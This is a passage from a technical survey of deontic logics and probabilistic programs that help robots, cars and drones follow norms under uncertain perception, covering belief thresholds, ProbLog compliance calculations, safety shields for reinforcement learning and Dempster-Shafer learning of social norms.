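Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the subjective and objective optima coincide under two conditions, locality and truthfulness. Locality requires that every norm's condition refer only to the robot's own beliefs, and that the robot have a definite belief about whether each norm exists. Truthfulness requires that all the robot's beliefs about fixed facts be correct.

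A designer can achieve locality by careful drafting, but truthfulness depends on the world. It is an extremely strong condition for a robot, and Engesser and Ciabattoni themselves call it an idealisation. If the car believes that the lane is empty after every clear reading, it is wrong about once in 86 times. The car could avoid false beliefs by never basing a belief on a fallible sensor, but then it could never rule out a cyclist and would never move right. The condition also requires all of the car's beliefs to be true at once. A car with 100 independent beliefs, each 99% likely to be true, has only a 37% chance of being right about all of them.

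If a cyclist in dark clothing is on the right and the car falsely believes that the lane is empty, the duty to move right applies and the prohibition doesn't. The car moves right and hits her without violating any norm, on either the objective or the subjective count. The two optima coincide because the rewritten norms refer only to the car's belief about the cyclist and not to the cyclist herself, so their agreement is no evidence that the car is safe.

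Under the original prohibition, F(r | c), there would have been a violation of weight 2. A designer should probably keep both versions, using the one about beliefs to choose actions and the one about facts to evaluate those actions afterwards.

### Deciding what counts as possible

If "possible" means "has a probability above zero", the car stays at 0.667 and at 0.0116 alike. To let it move, somebody has to choose a limit ε below which a possibility counts as ruled out:

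B̂ c is true if P(c) > ε

B c is true if P(c) ≥ 1 − ε

The limit must be below 0.5, since otherwise the car could believe both that there is a cyclist and that there isn't.

| ε | After an alarm (0.667) | After a clear reading (0.0116) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stay | Stay |
| 0.01 | Stay | Stay |
| 0.05 | Stay | Move right |

So defining a belief again requires a threshold. The formula that weighs the severity of errors can still set it, but norms whose errors differ in severity need different thresholds, so the designer would need several versions of B̂.

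The limit also means that the car either counts a possibility fully or ignores it. Engesser and Ciabattoni assume that the car trusts its own beliefs when it chooses, so a possibility it has ruled out doesn't affect the worst case. With a limit of 0.05, a cyclist with a probability of 0.051 counts as much as one with a probability of 0.99, while one with a probability of 0.049 doesn't count at all.

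Applying the limit to each atom separately also brings back the lottery paradox, because in this logic a car that believes two things also believes that both are true. If it rules out a child behind each of the twenty parked vans, it has to believe that there is no child on the street. It is better to apply the limit to complete states of the world. The software ranks these states by probability and discards the least likely ones as long as their total probability stays within ε. With the twenty vans, the states with exactly one child have a total probability of 0.37, so most of them have to remain and the car considers a child possible.

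The result depends on how finely the vocabulary distinguishes states. After a clear reading, the empty lane has a probability of 0.988. Suppose the software distinguishes 100 equally likely kinds of empty lane, by weather and fallen leaves, but only one kind of cyclist. Each kind of empty lane then has a probability of 0.0099, slightly less than the cyclist's 0.0116. With a limit of 0.05, the software discards five kinds of empty lane and keeps the cyclist, so the car stays. Without the atoms for weather and leaves, it would discard the cyclist and the car would move. A designer who uses this method should rank the states only by the atoms that matter for the norm.

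### Presumptions in law

Lawyers already write norms about doubt. The best-known example for armed robots is Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a treaty of 1977 that supplements the Geneva Conventions. When there is doubt about a person's status, "he or she must be considered a civilian", as *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* puts it. Let k stand for attacking the person and v for the person being a civilian. The combined effect of this presumption and the ban on attacking civilians is

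F(k | B̂ v)

The presumption sets no threshold for doubt. If any probability above zero counted, a soldier or machine with fallible senses could never attack anyone, which can't be what the drafters of a treaty on the conduct of war intended. So whoever programs the rule has to choose a threshold here too. The law applies a different test to an attacked population than to a single person. The population must be "predominantly civilian", according to a court ruling quoted by the Case Matrix Network, and the presence of some non-civilians doesn't change its civilian character.

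A further complication is that civilians who take a direct part in hostilities keep their status but lose their protection for as long as they do so, as the *Guide* explains. Let q stand for taking part. A programmer could add this exception in two ways:

- F(k | B̂ v ∧ ¬B q): do not attack a possible civilian unless you believe that she is taking part
- F(k | B̂ v ∧ ¬B̂ q): do not attack a possible civilian unless she might be taking part

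The two versions differ by one small mark over a letter, but the second would protect hardly anybody, because a robot can seldom rule out that a person it sees in a war zone is taking part in the fighting.

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, a module he described in 2009 for vetoing unlawful uses of force, was an early attempt to build a presumption against lethal force into a machine. The system could fire only if it had identified the target with sufficient certainty, the laws of war did not forbid the shot and the rules of engagement required it. The governor relied on the recognition system to measure that certainty, so this safeguard was only as reliable as the recognition system's probabilities.

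### Worst cases and averages

Engesser and Ciabattoni do not average over the possible states because the states may not be equally likely, and they reject the best case as unrealistic. Equal weights would also make the result depend on the vocabulary. With one state for a cyclist and one for an empty lane, moving right has an average cost of 1, the same as staying. Adding an atom that distinguishes adult cyclists from children splits the cyclist state in two and raises the average to 1.33, while the worst case remains 2.

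A robot with a belief state doesn't need equal weights, and the worst-case rule isn't reliably cautious for it. Suppose a further norm, with weight 3, requires the car to move right if a lorry behind it can't stop. There is no sign of such a lorry, but the car can't rule one out. The worst case is then 1 + 3 = 4 for staying and still 2 for moving right. The car therefore moves right after an alarm, towards a cyclist who is there two times in three, because of a lorry that almost certainly doesn't exist. If the lorry has a probability of one in a million, the expected penalty is 1.000003 for staying and 1.33 for moving right, so a car that used averages would stay.

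Other logicians do use averages. Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, presents a logic in which agents ought to choose the actions with the highest expected deontic value, which depends on how desirable and how likely the outcomes are. He applies it to the miners' puzzle, among other cases. With the original weights, the car would be obliged to stay after an alarm and to move right after a clear reading.

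*A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) also defines an "ought" that depends on the agent's beliefs ("stit" is short for "sees to it that"). If an agent ought to do something in this sense, the agent can do it knowingly, but it may not be what the agent ought to do given the actual facts. Jackson's doctor can't knowingly prescribe the cure, though she could do so by luck, so she has no duty in this sense to prescribe it.

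### Obligations with probabilities

Another group of logics attaches a probability to the obligation itself. In the main example of de Wit, Doder and Meyer (2023), in *Probabilistic Deontic Logics for Reasoning about Uncertain Norms*, somebody is trying to work out the rules of a library. Most of the evidence suggests that visitors have to be quiet, but people are talking at the checkout counter. With q for being quiet and w for probability, the conclusion might be

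w(O q) ≥ 0.9

De Wit and colleagues define the meaning of this formula using a set of states. Each state has a probability and a complete description of what is obligatory. Suppose there are four states with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and being quiet is obligatory in the first three. The probability that being quiet is obligatory is then 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.9. A second logic handles opinions about other people's opinions, such as "Ann is at least 90% sure that Bob gives the obligation a probability of at most 0.2".

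The uncertainty in the library is about which norms exist. The same formulas can describe uncertainty about the facts, as long as the norms don't conflict. The underlying logic doesn't allow an action to be both obligatory and forbidden, so the designer has to write the exception into the duty to yield, as O(r | e ∧ ¬c). After an alarm, the probabilities are then

w(F r) = 0.667 and w(O r) = 0.333

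This gives "forbidden with probability 0.667" a precise meaning, but De Wit and colleagues give no rule for using it to choose an action. The figure also doesn't indicate where the uncertainty comes from. It would still be 0.667 if the car could see the cyclist clearly but was only two-thirds sure that the prohibition exists, and then looking at the road again wouldn't help.

The second logic can also express a norm with an explicit limit. It uses whole numbers in place of fractions, so "if a cyclist is at least 5% likely, moving right is forbidden" becomes

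20 × w(c) ≥ 1 → F r

This avoids the vagueness of "possible", but it relies on the ordinary "if" that Engesser and Ciabattoni reject for conditional norms.

In *A Probabilistic Deontic Argumentation Framework*, Riveret, Oren and Sartor (2020) ask how likely it is that uncertain facts trigger a norm and that somebody then violates or obeys it. They deliberately leave aside the choice of action, but their probabilities of violation are what a robot needs to make that choice if it also has weights for the norms.

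### Uncertainty without probabilities

*Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2017) argues that probability can't represent some kinds of uncertainty about norms. A probabilistic model needs a complete list of the relevant statements, an account of how they depend on each other and a number for each. It also has to assume that these relationships stay the same. Norms often don't meet these requirements, because legislators and courts change them and add new ones, and a car can't assign a probability to a traffic rule nobody has thought of yet.

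They also point out that the meaning of a word depends on the purpose of the sentence. "If you press the brake pedal, the car slows down" isn't about cars on a scrapheap. But a mechanic looking for spare parts might reason that any car built since 2009 complies with the emissions rules, and then the cars on the scrapheap are the relevant ones. Similarly, whether "cyclist" includes a woman pushing a bicycle across the road depends on whom the norm is meant to protect, so a better camera wouldn't settle it, and a probability would be a strange kind of answer.

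The argument is convincing for rules and meanings that nobody has listed in advance. It is weaker for a known set of candidate rules, since de Wit and colleagues show how to assign probabilities to such rules.

Besold and colleagues translate norms into a neural network whose inputs describe the situation and whose outputs are obligations. Each rule has its own unit in the layer between inputs and outputs, and training on examples can add or change norms. They tested the method on 26 rules for robot football. One rule forbids colliding with an opponent, and a contrary-to-duty obligation requires the robot to minimise the impact if it does collide.

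With 20 rules built in and six left to learn, the network produced exactly the right set of obligations in only 5.38% of test cases, hardly better than the 5.13% of a network that started with no rules. The figure improved, to 91.18% at best, only when Besold and colleagues built in 24 or all 26 of the rules, and with all 26 there were no unseen rules left to test. The network did better at learning which of two known rules takes precedence, with success rates of 95%, 93% and 87% for three pairs. These experiments show that a network can learn some norms without using probabilities, but Besold and colleagues didn't test a probabilistic method, so we can't tell whether one would have done worse.

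The translation's handling of missing facts also matters for safety. It writes exceptions with "negation as failure", under which "not c" is true whenever the program can't establish c. A rule to move right for an emergency vehicle unless there is a cyclist would therefore apply whenever the program can't prove that there is a cyclist. In the notation of Engesser and Ciabattoni, the exception depends on B c when it should depend on B̂ c. The language also has an ordinary negation, so a programmer can require proof that there is no cyclist, but she has to know that the two negations differ.

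## Computing the probability that a plan obeys the rules

Thresholds and belief operators both turn a probability into a yes or no before the rules apply. Another approach keeps the probability and calculates how likely an action is to obey the rules. Its main tool is the probabilistic logic program, a set of logical rules whose facts have probabilities.

### Trolleys with uncertain facts

Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira (2012), in *Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, made an early attempt of this kind, using the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and Hank can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. Normally the five are certain to die if Hank does nothing, but here they can help each other off the track. Each has a probability of 0.6 of getting help. A person without help dies, and a person with help dies with probability 0.4. The probability that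 any particular person dies is therefore

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64

and the probability that all five die is 0.64⁵ ≈ 0.107. The program multiplies this by five and compares the result with the one death that diverting the trolley would cause. Since 5 × 0.107 ≈ 0.54 is less than 1, Hank should do nothing. If a person with help dies with probability 0.6 instead, the probability that all five die rises to 0.254. This is above 1/5, so Hank should divert the trolley.

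The probabilities are correct, but the program compares them wrongly because it counts only the case in which all five die and ignores the cases in which two, three or four die. The expected number of deaths is 5 × 0.64 = 3.2, so a rule that compared expected deaths would divert the trolley in both versions.

A second case shows how much Ian's decision depends on the weights. He can push a man off a bridge, hoping the man will survive and throw a switch that diverts the trolley. Five deaths have a utility of −5, and the man's revenge on Ian has a utility of −10. If revenge has a probability of 0.6, pushing has an expected utility of −6, so Ian lets the five die even if they are certain to die without his help and the plan is certain to save them. Han and colleagues comment that the decision maker's own benefit and safety come first here, but this is only because they gave revenge twice the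 weight of five deaths.

In Han and colleagues' last example, a man has died on the track and nobody saw whether Ian pushed him deliberately. The program returns a guilty verdict if the probability of a deliberate push is above 0.95 and a not guilty verdict if it is below 0.6. For probabilities between these, it gives no verdict and the jury needs more evidence. If Ian wasn't running and the bridge wasn't slippery, the probability is 0.97. If the jury knows only that the bridge wasn't slippery, it is about 0.8. The program still uses thresholds, but it applies them to the conclusion rather than to each piece of evidence. They present the work as a proof of principle, not as an ethics for machines.

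### Summing over possible worlds

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, set out how such programs work in ProbLog, a widely used language for them. Suppose the car has had an alarm for a cyclist and is only 90% sure that the vehicle behind it is an emergency vehicle. Its program could be:

- 0.9 :: e
- 0.667 :: c
- violation if the car moves right and c
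- violation if the car stays and e and not c

The last line builds the exception for cyclists into the duty to yield. Each fact is either true or false, so two facts make four possible worlds. The language treats the facts as independent, which means that the probability of a world w is a simple product:

P(w) = Π p_i (for facts true in w) × Π (1 − p_i) (for facts false in w)

Within a world nothing is uncertain, so ordinary logic determines whether there is a violation. The probability of any statement q is then the total probability of the worlds in which it holds:

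P(q) = Σ P(w) over all worlds w in which q is true

| Emergency vehicle | Cyclist | Probability | Move right | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.600 | Violates | Complies |
| Yes | No | 0.300 | Complies | Violates |
| No | Yes | 0.067 | Violates | Complies |
| No | No | 0.033 | Complies | Complies |

Moving right complies with probability 0.333 and staying complies with probability 0.70.

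Detachment causes no trouble here, because it takes place inside a world where the condition is either true or false. The method also avoids the errors that come from applying a threshold to each part of a condition, because it calculates the probability of the whole condition. The programmer has to remember to write rules connecting any facts that depend on each other.

### Maps that may be wrong

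Much of the work on real robots concerns drones and comes from Simon Kohaut's group at TU Darmstadt and the Honda Research Institute Europe. Whether a drone is allowed to fly somewhere depends on where the roads, buildings and parks are, and a map drawn by volunteers can be several metres off.

In *Probabilistic Mission Design for Neuro-Symbolic Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Kohaut, Flade and colleagues (2025) account for errors in the map by making 50 copies and shifting the features in each by random amounts. For any point in the air, their software, ProMis, measures the distance to the nearest road in every copy. The mean and spread of those distances become a fact in the program. Suppose the mean is 17 metres, the standard deviation is 3 metres and the law requires more than 15 metres. The drone complies at that point with probability 0.75, although the original map would show the point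 as legal.

Other facts can come from the weather or cameras. In one of their programs, fog has a probability of 0.1, and the drone has to stay within 50 metres of its operator in fog and within 100 metres in clear air. At 80 metres it complies with probability 0.9. Repeating the calculation over a grid of points produces a map of probabilities that a route planner can use. An operator who can't write logic can describe the rules to a large language model, which writes the program. The compiler catches syntax errors, but a program with the wrong distance in it will still compile.

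Kohaut, Hohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Many-Objective Optimization in Probabilistic Mission Design*, planned routes across Paris with such maps, accounting for energy, noise, radio reception and the risk to people below. Their planner returns a set of routes, none of which can be improved on one criterion without getting worse on another. A clearance test then averages the probability of compliance over the waypoints of the chosen route and compares the average with a threshold. This is a poor test because an average can hide a certain violation. With waypoints every 5 metres, a route of about a kilometre has 200 of them. If ten are certainly inside a forbidden zone and the rest are certainly legal, the average is 0.95, although the drone is certain to break the law for some 50 metres. Checking the lowest probability on the route would reveal the violation.

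### Do the others obey the rules?

Rules can also help a robot estimate where other road users are, since most of them obey the rules. Suppose a blurred reading of a vehicle's position fits two lanes equally well, one open and one closed to traffic. If the program gives the vehicle a 0.95 probability of complying with the rules in the open lane and 0.05 in the closed lane, the vehicle is probably in the open lane.

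Kohaut's group developed this idea in *The Constitutional Filter* (2024). Since the rule base may be wrong and drivers may ignore it, the filter has a trust ratio τ between 0 and 1. It replaces the probability of compliance p with

τ × p + (1 − τ) × 1

The trust level τ ranges from 0, where the filter ignores the rules, to 1, where it relies on them completely. In the example, the open lane has a probability of 0.95 at τ = 1. At τ = 0.8, the two values become 0.96 and 0.24, and the probability falls to 0.80. Trust can depend on features such as the type of vehicle or its speed, and the group sets it to the value that makes the estimates most accurate on recorded data.

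An estimate that relies on the rules will be least accurate for people who break them, such as the woman in Tempe, who was crossing away from any crosswalk. A trust ratio that is best on average may be too high for these people.

### A drone's rules, worked by hand

Kohaut, Divo and colleagues (2025), in *The Constitutional Controller*, used the same kind of program to steer a small drone over coloured blocks. Their published example has four uncertain facts about one location:

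- The drone is over a red block with probability 0.2.
- The distance to the nearest yellow block follows a normal distribution with mean 1.0 and spread 0.2.
- The drone is over a green block with probability 0.1.
- Its speed follows a normal distribution with mean 0.3 and spread 0.1.

It also has three rules. The drone must not be over red, must be more than 0.1 from yellow, and must either not be over green or be flying slower than 0.8 metres per second.

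If the spreads are standard deviations, the distance limit is 4.5 of them below the mean and the speed limit is 5 above it, so both conditions are practically certain to hold. Four facts make 16 worlds, of which three comply with all the rules. The drone is away from red and yellow in all three:

- not over green, slow: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72
- over green, slow: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
- not over green, fast: practically 0

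The total is 0.80. In other words, nearly all the doubt comes from the red block. (If the spreads are variances, the total is 0.78.)

If the drone flew at a speed of about 1.0 instead of 0.3, it would almost certainly break the limit over green, and the probability of compliance would fall to 0.72. This figure is slightly too high if the blocks stand side by side, because the program treats "over red" and "over green" as independent, but the drone can't be over both at once. The correct figure is then 0.70. ProbLog has a notation for mutually exclusive facts, but the example doesn't use it.

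### Allowing for the drone's own errors

A drone doesn't fly exactly where its controller sends it, and it usually strays further at higher speeds. Kohaut and colleagues model this with what they call "self-doubt", a probability distribution of the difference between where the drone should be and where it is, given its speed, heading and controller tuning. They learned the distribution by fitting a neural network to recorded test flights, which included figures of eight.

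The controller then averages compliance over the places where the drone might end up:

P_θ(comply) = ∫ P(comply at x) × δ(x | θ) dx

Here δ is the learned distribution and θ stands for speed, heading and tuning. Suppose the drone flies down the middle of a gap with 10 cm to spare on each side. If its sideways error has a standard deviation of 4 cm at low speed, the drone stays inside the gap with probability 0.99. If the standard deviation grows to 12 cm at high speed, the probability falls to 0.60. Whether a gap is acceptable can therefore depend on the drone's speed.

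In the experiment, a very small four-rotor drone called a Crazyflie flew back and forth between two landing pads. It could take a short, risky route between yellow blocks, a medium route over green blocks with a speed limit, or a long route without restrictions. The baseline, ProMis, used the same rules and map but did not model control error. The drone made 15 flights with each method at each of three speeds.

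The baseline always took the short route and crashed in 11 of its 45 flights. All 11 crashes must have happened at the highest speed, where Kohaut and colleagues report a failure rate of 73.33%, or 11 out of 15. Their controller switched routes as the speed increased and never crashed. When it could also choose its speed, it slowed down for the green blocks and sped up again afterwards.

This is good evidence that a drone should take its control errors into account. It is weaker evidence about uncertain perception, since both methods had the same information about the blocks. The testbed was also small, and the blocks didn't move. Even if the controller's true crash rate at high speed were 18%, it would have about a one in twenty chance of completing 15 fast flights without a crash. At the middle speed, the baseline took the riskier route and never crashed, so the controller's safer route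 had no measurable benefit there.

### Shields for robots that learn

A robot that learns by trial and error will try dangerous actions unless something stops it. A shield is a program that blocks actions that violate a safety rule. Most shields need definite facts, so a sensor that estimates a 0.4 probability of fire ahead has to report "no fire".

Yang and colleagues replace blocking with reweighting. If the robot would choose action a with probability π(a), the shielded probability is

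π⁺(a) = π(a) × P(safe | a) / Σ_b π(b) × P(safe | b)

where a probabilistic logic program supplies P(safe | a). In their example, there is an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. Suppose the robot would accelerate half the time and otherwise brake, which is always safe. The shield reduces the probability of accelerating from 0.5 to 0.14 / 0.64 ≈ 0.22.

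Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded robot is always at least as safe as the original, but it may not be safe enough. In this example, it still crashes in 16% of such situations. If the robot had learned to accelerate 99% of the time, the shield would reduce this only to about 97%. They therefore add a penalty of −log P(safe) during training, which teaches the robot to avoid such habits. With noisy sensors, using the shield and the penalty together led to 15.5% fewer violations than using the shield alone.

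The paper tests the method in two simple grid games and a car-racing game, with sensors that were more than 99% accurate. The method led to 51.3% fewer violations than learning without safety measures and 24.5% fewer than a shield that blocks actions based on rounded sensor values. The paper attributes harm to the rounding. But with perfect sensors, where there was nothing to round, the advantage over the blocking shield was 25.7%, so most of the advantage probably came from how the robot learns. A blocking shield keeps rejected actions out of the learning process, whereas reweighting lets the robot learn from the safety of every available action.

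The shield normally checks only one step ahead, which is too short for a car that needs several seconds to stop. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) apply it to longer manoeuvres, such as driving to the next intersection, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*. They multiply the safety probabilities of the individual steps and train a neural network to predict the average product from experience. In a simulated town where the vehicle sometimes repeated its last move instead of making the chosen one, this led to 98% fewer violations than the one-step shield when they trained the network beforehand, and 75% fewer when it learned along the way. The simulated sensors had no noise, so the tests don't show how well the method works with bad perception. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the steps are independent given the route, which is false when a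 camera keeps missing the same pedestrian.

### The cost of exact answers

With 40 facts there are already about a trillion possible worlds. Programs avoid listing the worlds by compiling the rules into a circuit, a network of additions and multiplications that shares intermediate results. Evaluating a circuit takes time proportional to its size, but the size can grow exponentially. Yang and colleagues measured this by making their shield look further ahead:

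| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Time per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 s |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 s |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 s |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 s |

Looking three steps ahead instead of one reduced violations by about 30%, so the extra foresight was useful while it was affordable.

For a similar reason, ProMis was too slow to use in flight. A full update over part of New York took about 42 seconds, and a drone at 100 km/h travels more than a kilometre in that time. To speed up updates, Kohaut, Flade and colleagues (2026), in *Right in Time*, group the facts by how often they change, since roads and parks stay where they are, ships move slowly and drones move fast. Their software stores the result for each group and recalculates it only when one of the group's facts changes noticeably. In tests with recorded ship movements and simulated drones,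 this reduced an update to about a tenth of a second on a desktop computer.

The answers are exact for each point, but a grid of 200 by 200 points over 64 square kilometres has one only about every 40 metres, and some of the rules concern distances of 15 and 35 metres. Kohaut and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed grid can be inaccurate, and that the initial compilation can still be slow for very large rule sets. The published rules also seem to contain a slip, which exact inference can't detect. One rule permits flight within 35 metres of a primary road and another within 15 metres, so the second has no effect.

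### From points to a whole route

The Constitutional Controller chooses the route with the lowest total cost:

cost = Σ over points x of [−α × log P_θ(comply at x) + β × travel time]

In the flights, α was 2 and β was 1. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, and the product equals the probability of complying along the whole route only if the points are independent. If a route has 100 independent points, each with a 0.99 probability of compliance, the drone complies throughout with probability 0.37. But if the only uncertainty is whether the whole map is shifted, the drone complies either everywhere or nowhere, and the probability of complying throughout is 0.99.

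The result also depends on how fine the grid is. With twice as many points, the product falls to 0.13, although the drone flies the same route in the same time. A finer grid therefore makes the drone more cautious even if α stays the same. ProMis already generates 50 shifted maps, so one remedy would be to check the whole route against each map and count how often it complies.

The weight α converts the risk of a violation into a penalty in units of travel time. For a small risk p, −log(1 − p) is approximately p, so a 1% risk of a violation at one point adds a penalty of about 0.02 units. This is close to Huemer's proposal to give every violation a finite weight and multiply that weight by the violation's probability. The penalty rises more steeply for large risks, to 1.4 at 50% and 9.2 at 99%, and becomes infinite when a violation is certain. An infinite penalty amounts to an absolute prohibition,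 but fallible sensors hardly ever trigger it.

Kohaut and colleagues accept that the weights shape the drone's behaviour and that each new source of control error may require fresh tuning. They also write that α = 0 would reproduce the baseline, but under their formula it would remove the rules from the cost. Reproducing the baseline would require keeping α and setting the control error to zero. The Paris planner postpones the choice of weights by first presenting several routes, so an operator can compare real alternatives, though someone must still make the choice.

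### One probability for all the rules

The controller combines all its rules into a single statement, "the drone complies", and a violation of any rule makes that statement false. Going slightly too fast over a green block therefore counts as much as flying over a red one. This can reverse a decision. Take the original norms of the traffic example, in which staying always breaks the duty to yield (weight 1) and moving right breaks the prohibition (weight 2) if there is a cyclist. After an alarm, with the emergency vehicle certainly there, the probabilities of full compliance are

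move right: 0.333

stay: 0

A car that maximised this probability would steer towards a spot where there is a two-in-three chance of a cyclist. It would be following the rule "do whatever is most likely to be objectively right", which Jackson's case refuted.

Contrary-to-duty obligations disappear entirely. Suppose a drone must not enter a closed zone (z) and must report to the operator (t) if it does. Full compliance requires

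¬z ∧ (¬z ∨ t)

which is logically equivalent to ¬z. Reporting makes no difference to the result, because in every world where the duty to report arises, the drone has already failed to comply.

Both problems come from asking for one probability, and the language doesn't require that. A designer can ask for the probability that an action violates each norm separately, and then add up the weights:

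expected weight = Σ_i W_i × P(violation of norm i)

After an alarm, this keeps the car in its lane, as Huemer's proposal did. A drone that has entered the zone now has a reason to report, because reporting avoids a second violation. The sum is correct even if the violations depend on each other, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The designer again has to supply the weights, which seemed unnecessary with a single probability of compliance.

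Exceptions are easier to handle, since the programmer can write them into the rules with "or" and "not", as in the speed limit over green blocks. But each new exception requires editing the old rule. The defeasible logic that Waldner and colleagues used for their robot arm instead lets a stronger rule override a weaker one.

"Not" carries the same risk here as in the rules that Besold and colleagues translated, because a missing fact counts as false. Suppose a rule forbids flying over red blocks. If the camera overlooks a red block under the planned path, the computed probability that the plan obeys the rule is 1. If the camera had reported the block with a probability of 0.2, the result would have been 0.8. A designer can reduce this risk by giving every location a small probability of containing something that the sensors missed. That probability has to be a single number unless the language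 accepts belief functions, which can leave part of the probability unassigned.

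## Learning norms whose support is itself uncertain

Programs that compute the probability of compliance use rules written by a designer. That works for traffic law, but many of the rules a robot should follow are unwritten and vary from place to place. A robot that moves between a library, an office and a kitchen has to learn from people whether it may talk in each one. The evidence they give is incomplete and conflicting, so the robot is uncertain about the norm as well as the scene.

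Uncertainty about a norm's support is still factual uncertainty, because a perfect survey of what people in a certain place expect would resolve it. The survey wouldn't remove moral uncertainty. A care robot might establish that everybody on a ward enters patients' rooms without knocking and that nobody objects, but there could still be reason to doubt that this is right.

### Masses, belief and plausibility

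Much of the work on learned norms uses Dempster-Shafer theory, which Glenn Shafer set out in a book of 1976. It starts from a list Θ of possibilities, exactly one of which is true. Ordinary probability divides a total of 1 among the single possibilities. Dempster-Shafer theory divides it among sets of possibilities. The share m(A) that a set A receives is its mass, and mass on a set with several members supports the set as a whole without favouring any of them. Two numbers then describe the support for A:

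Bel(A) = Σ m(B) over all sets B contained in A

Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A)

The belief Bel(A) is the mass that definitely supports A, and the plausibility Pl(A) is all the mass that doesn't count against it. They are lower and upper bounds on the probability of A.

*Integrating Belief Domains into Probabilistic Logic Programs* (Azzolini, Riguzzi and Swift, 2025) illustrates this with an urn. We know that 30% of the balls are red, 10% are blue and the other 60% are either blue or yellow. The mass of 0.6 goes to the set {blue, yellow} because we don't know how to split it between the two colors. The probability of drawing a blue ball is then between 0.1 and 0.7, and the probability of drawing a yellow one is between 0 and 0.6.

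A car can use the same method to distinguish noise from ignorance, which an ordinary belief state does not do. If a well-tested sensor puts the chance of a cyclist at one half, the masses are 0.5 for a cyclist and 0.5 for an empty lane, and the interval for a cyclist is [0.5, 0.5]. If the car has no information, all the mass goes to {cyclist, empty lane} and the interval is [0, 1].

### Combining two sources, and when they conflict

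Dempster's rule combines two independent sources by multiplying their masses. Each product goes to whatever the two sets have in common:

m(A) = Σ m₁(B) × m₂(C) / (1 − K), summed over all B and C whose overlap is exactly A

K, the conflict, is the total of the products whose sets have no elements in common. The rule discards these products and scales up the rest so that they sum to 1.

Suppose a robot in a library sees people chatting and assigns a mass of 0.6 to "talking is allowed", leaving 0.4 undecided. It also sees a half-hidden sign that seems to ban talking, and assigns 0.7 to "not allowed", leaving 0.3 undecided.

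| | Sign: not allowed (0.7) | Sign: undecided (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| People: allowed (0.6) | Conflict, 0.42 | Allowed, 0.18 |
| People: undecided (0.4) | Not allowed, 0.28 | Undecided, 0.12 |

Dividing by 1 − 0.42 = 0.58 gives 0.31 for "allowed", 0.48 for "not allowed" and 0.21 undecided. The interval for "allowed" is therefore [0.31, 0.52].

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, raised the best-known objection to Dempster's rule. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. They share only the tumour diagnosis, so the rule discards 0.9999 of the total and makes the tumour certain, though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

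One reply is that the doctors' figures cause the problem. Each doctor gave the other's diagnosis a probability of exactly zero, and if both are right about that, only the tumour is left. Ordinary probability theory gives the same result if we treat the doctors' statements as independent evidence and the three diagnoses as equally likely beforehand. Another reply is to discount each source for unreliability before combining them. If we move 1% of each doctor's mass to "undecided", the tumour's mass falls to about 0.015, and meningitis and concussion get 0.49 each. I find this repair mostly convincing, but it requires an estimate of each source's reliability, and a robot may not have one for a stranger in a library.

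Other theorists change the rule instead. Some assign the conflicting mass to "undecided", and others average the sources. Azzolini and colleagues avoid Dempster's rule in their system because of such criticism.

### Norms with an interval

In 2017, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, attached these intervals to norms. Their format has a deontic operator, a context, an action and an interval [α, β] for the support that the norm has. Their examples for a library include:

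- being quiet is obligatory: [0.9, 1]
- reading is permitted: [0.8, 0.95]
- talking is obligatory: [0, 0.3]
- talking is forbidden: [0.3, 0.6]

The centre of the interval is the estimate, and a wider interval indicates less evidence. Sarathy and colleagues call the third interval narrow and the fourth wider, but both have a width of 0.3 and differ only in their centres. A centre near 0.5 can mean that people disagree, which is not the same as having little evidence.

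### How far people agree

The data come from two experiments in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017). In the first, 100 people looked at photographs of everyday scenes and had a minute for each to type what one is allowed, not allowed or supposed to do there. For the library, 84% of those asked about permissions typed "reading", but only 32% typed "being quiet". Norms also varied a lot between scenes. Among the seven most frequent permissions for each of the eight scenes (56 entries in total), only five actions appeared for more than one scene.

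In the second experiment, 360 people judged 14 actions for each photograph. Seven were the most frequent answers for that scene, and seven came from other scenes. The table gives the share of judgements that an action was permitted.

| | The scene's own actions | Actions from other scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Library | 99% | 43% |
| Jogging path | 99% | 75% |
| All eight scenes | 97.2% | 66.1% |

People agree almost completely about a norm when asked directly, even if few would have mentioned it themselves. A robot that counted how often people bring up a norm would therefore underestimate its support. The right-hand column matters more for a robot, since hardly anyone needs to be told that reading is allowed in a library. It is harder to judge whether talking is allowed there, and only 42% said it was.

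### What the algorithm recovered

The algorithm starts with the interval [0, 1] for every norm and updates it after each person's answer:

new belief = p₁ × old belief + p₂ × (belief given this answer)

It updates the plausibility in the same way. The weights p₁ and p₂ sum to 1. The last term is 1 for both bounds if the answer is a plain yes, and 0 for both if it is a plain no. With p₂ = 0.1, two yeses followed by a no change the interval from [0, 1] to [0.10, 1], then to [0.19, 1], and then to [0.17, 0.90].

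In a test with judgements from 30 people per scene, the intervals narrowed toward the actual rates of agreement. This happened separately for the library and the jogging path, even for actions such as running that people judge differently in the two places.

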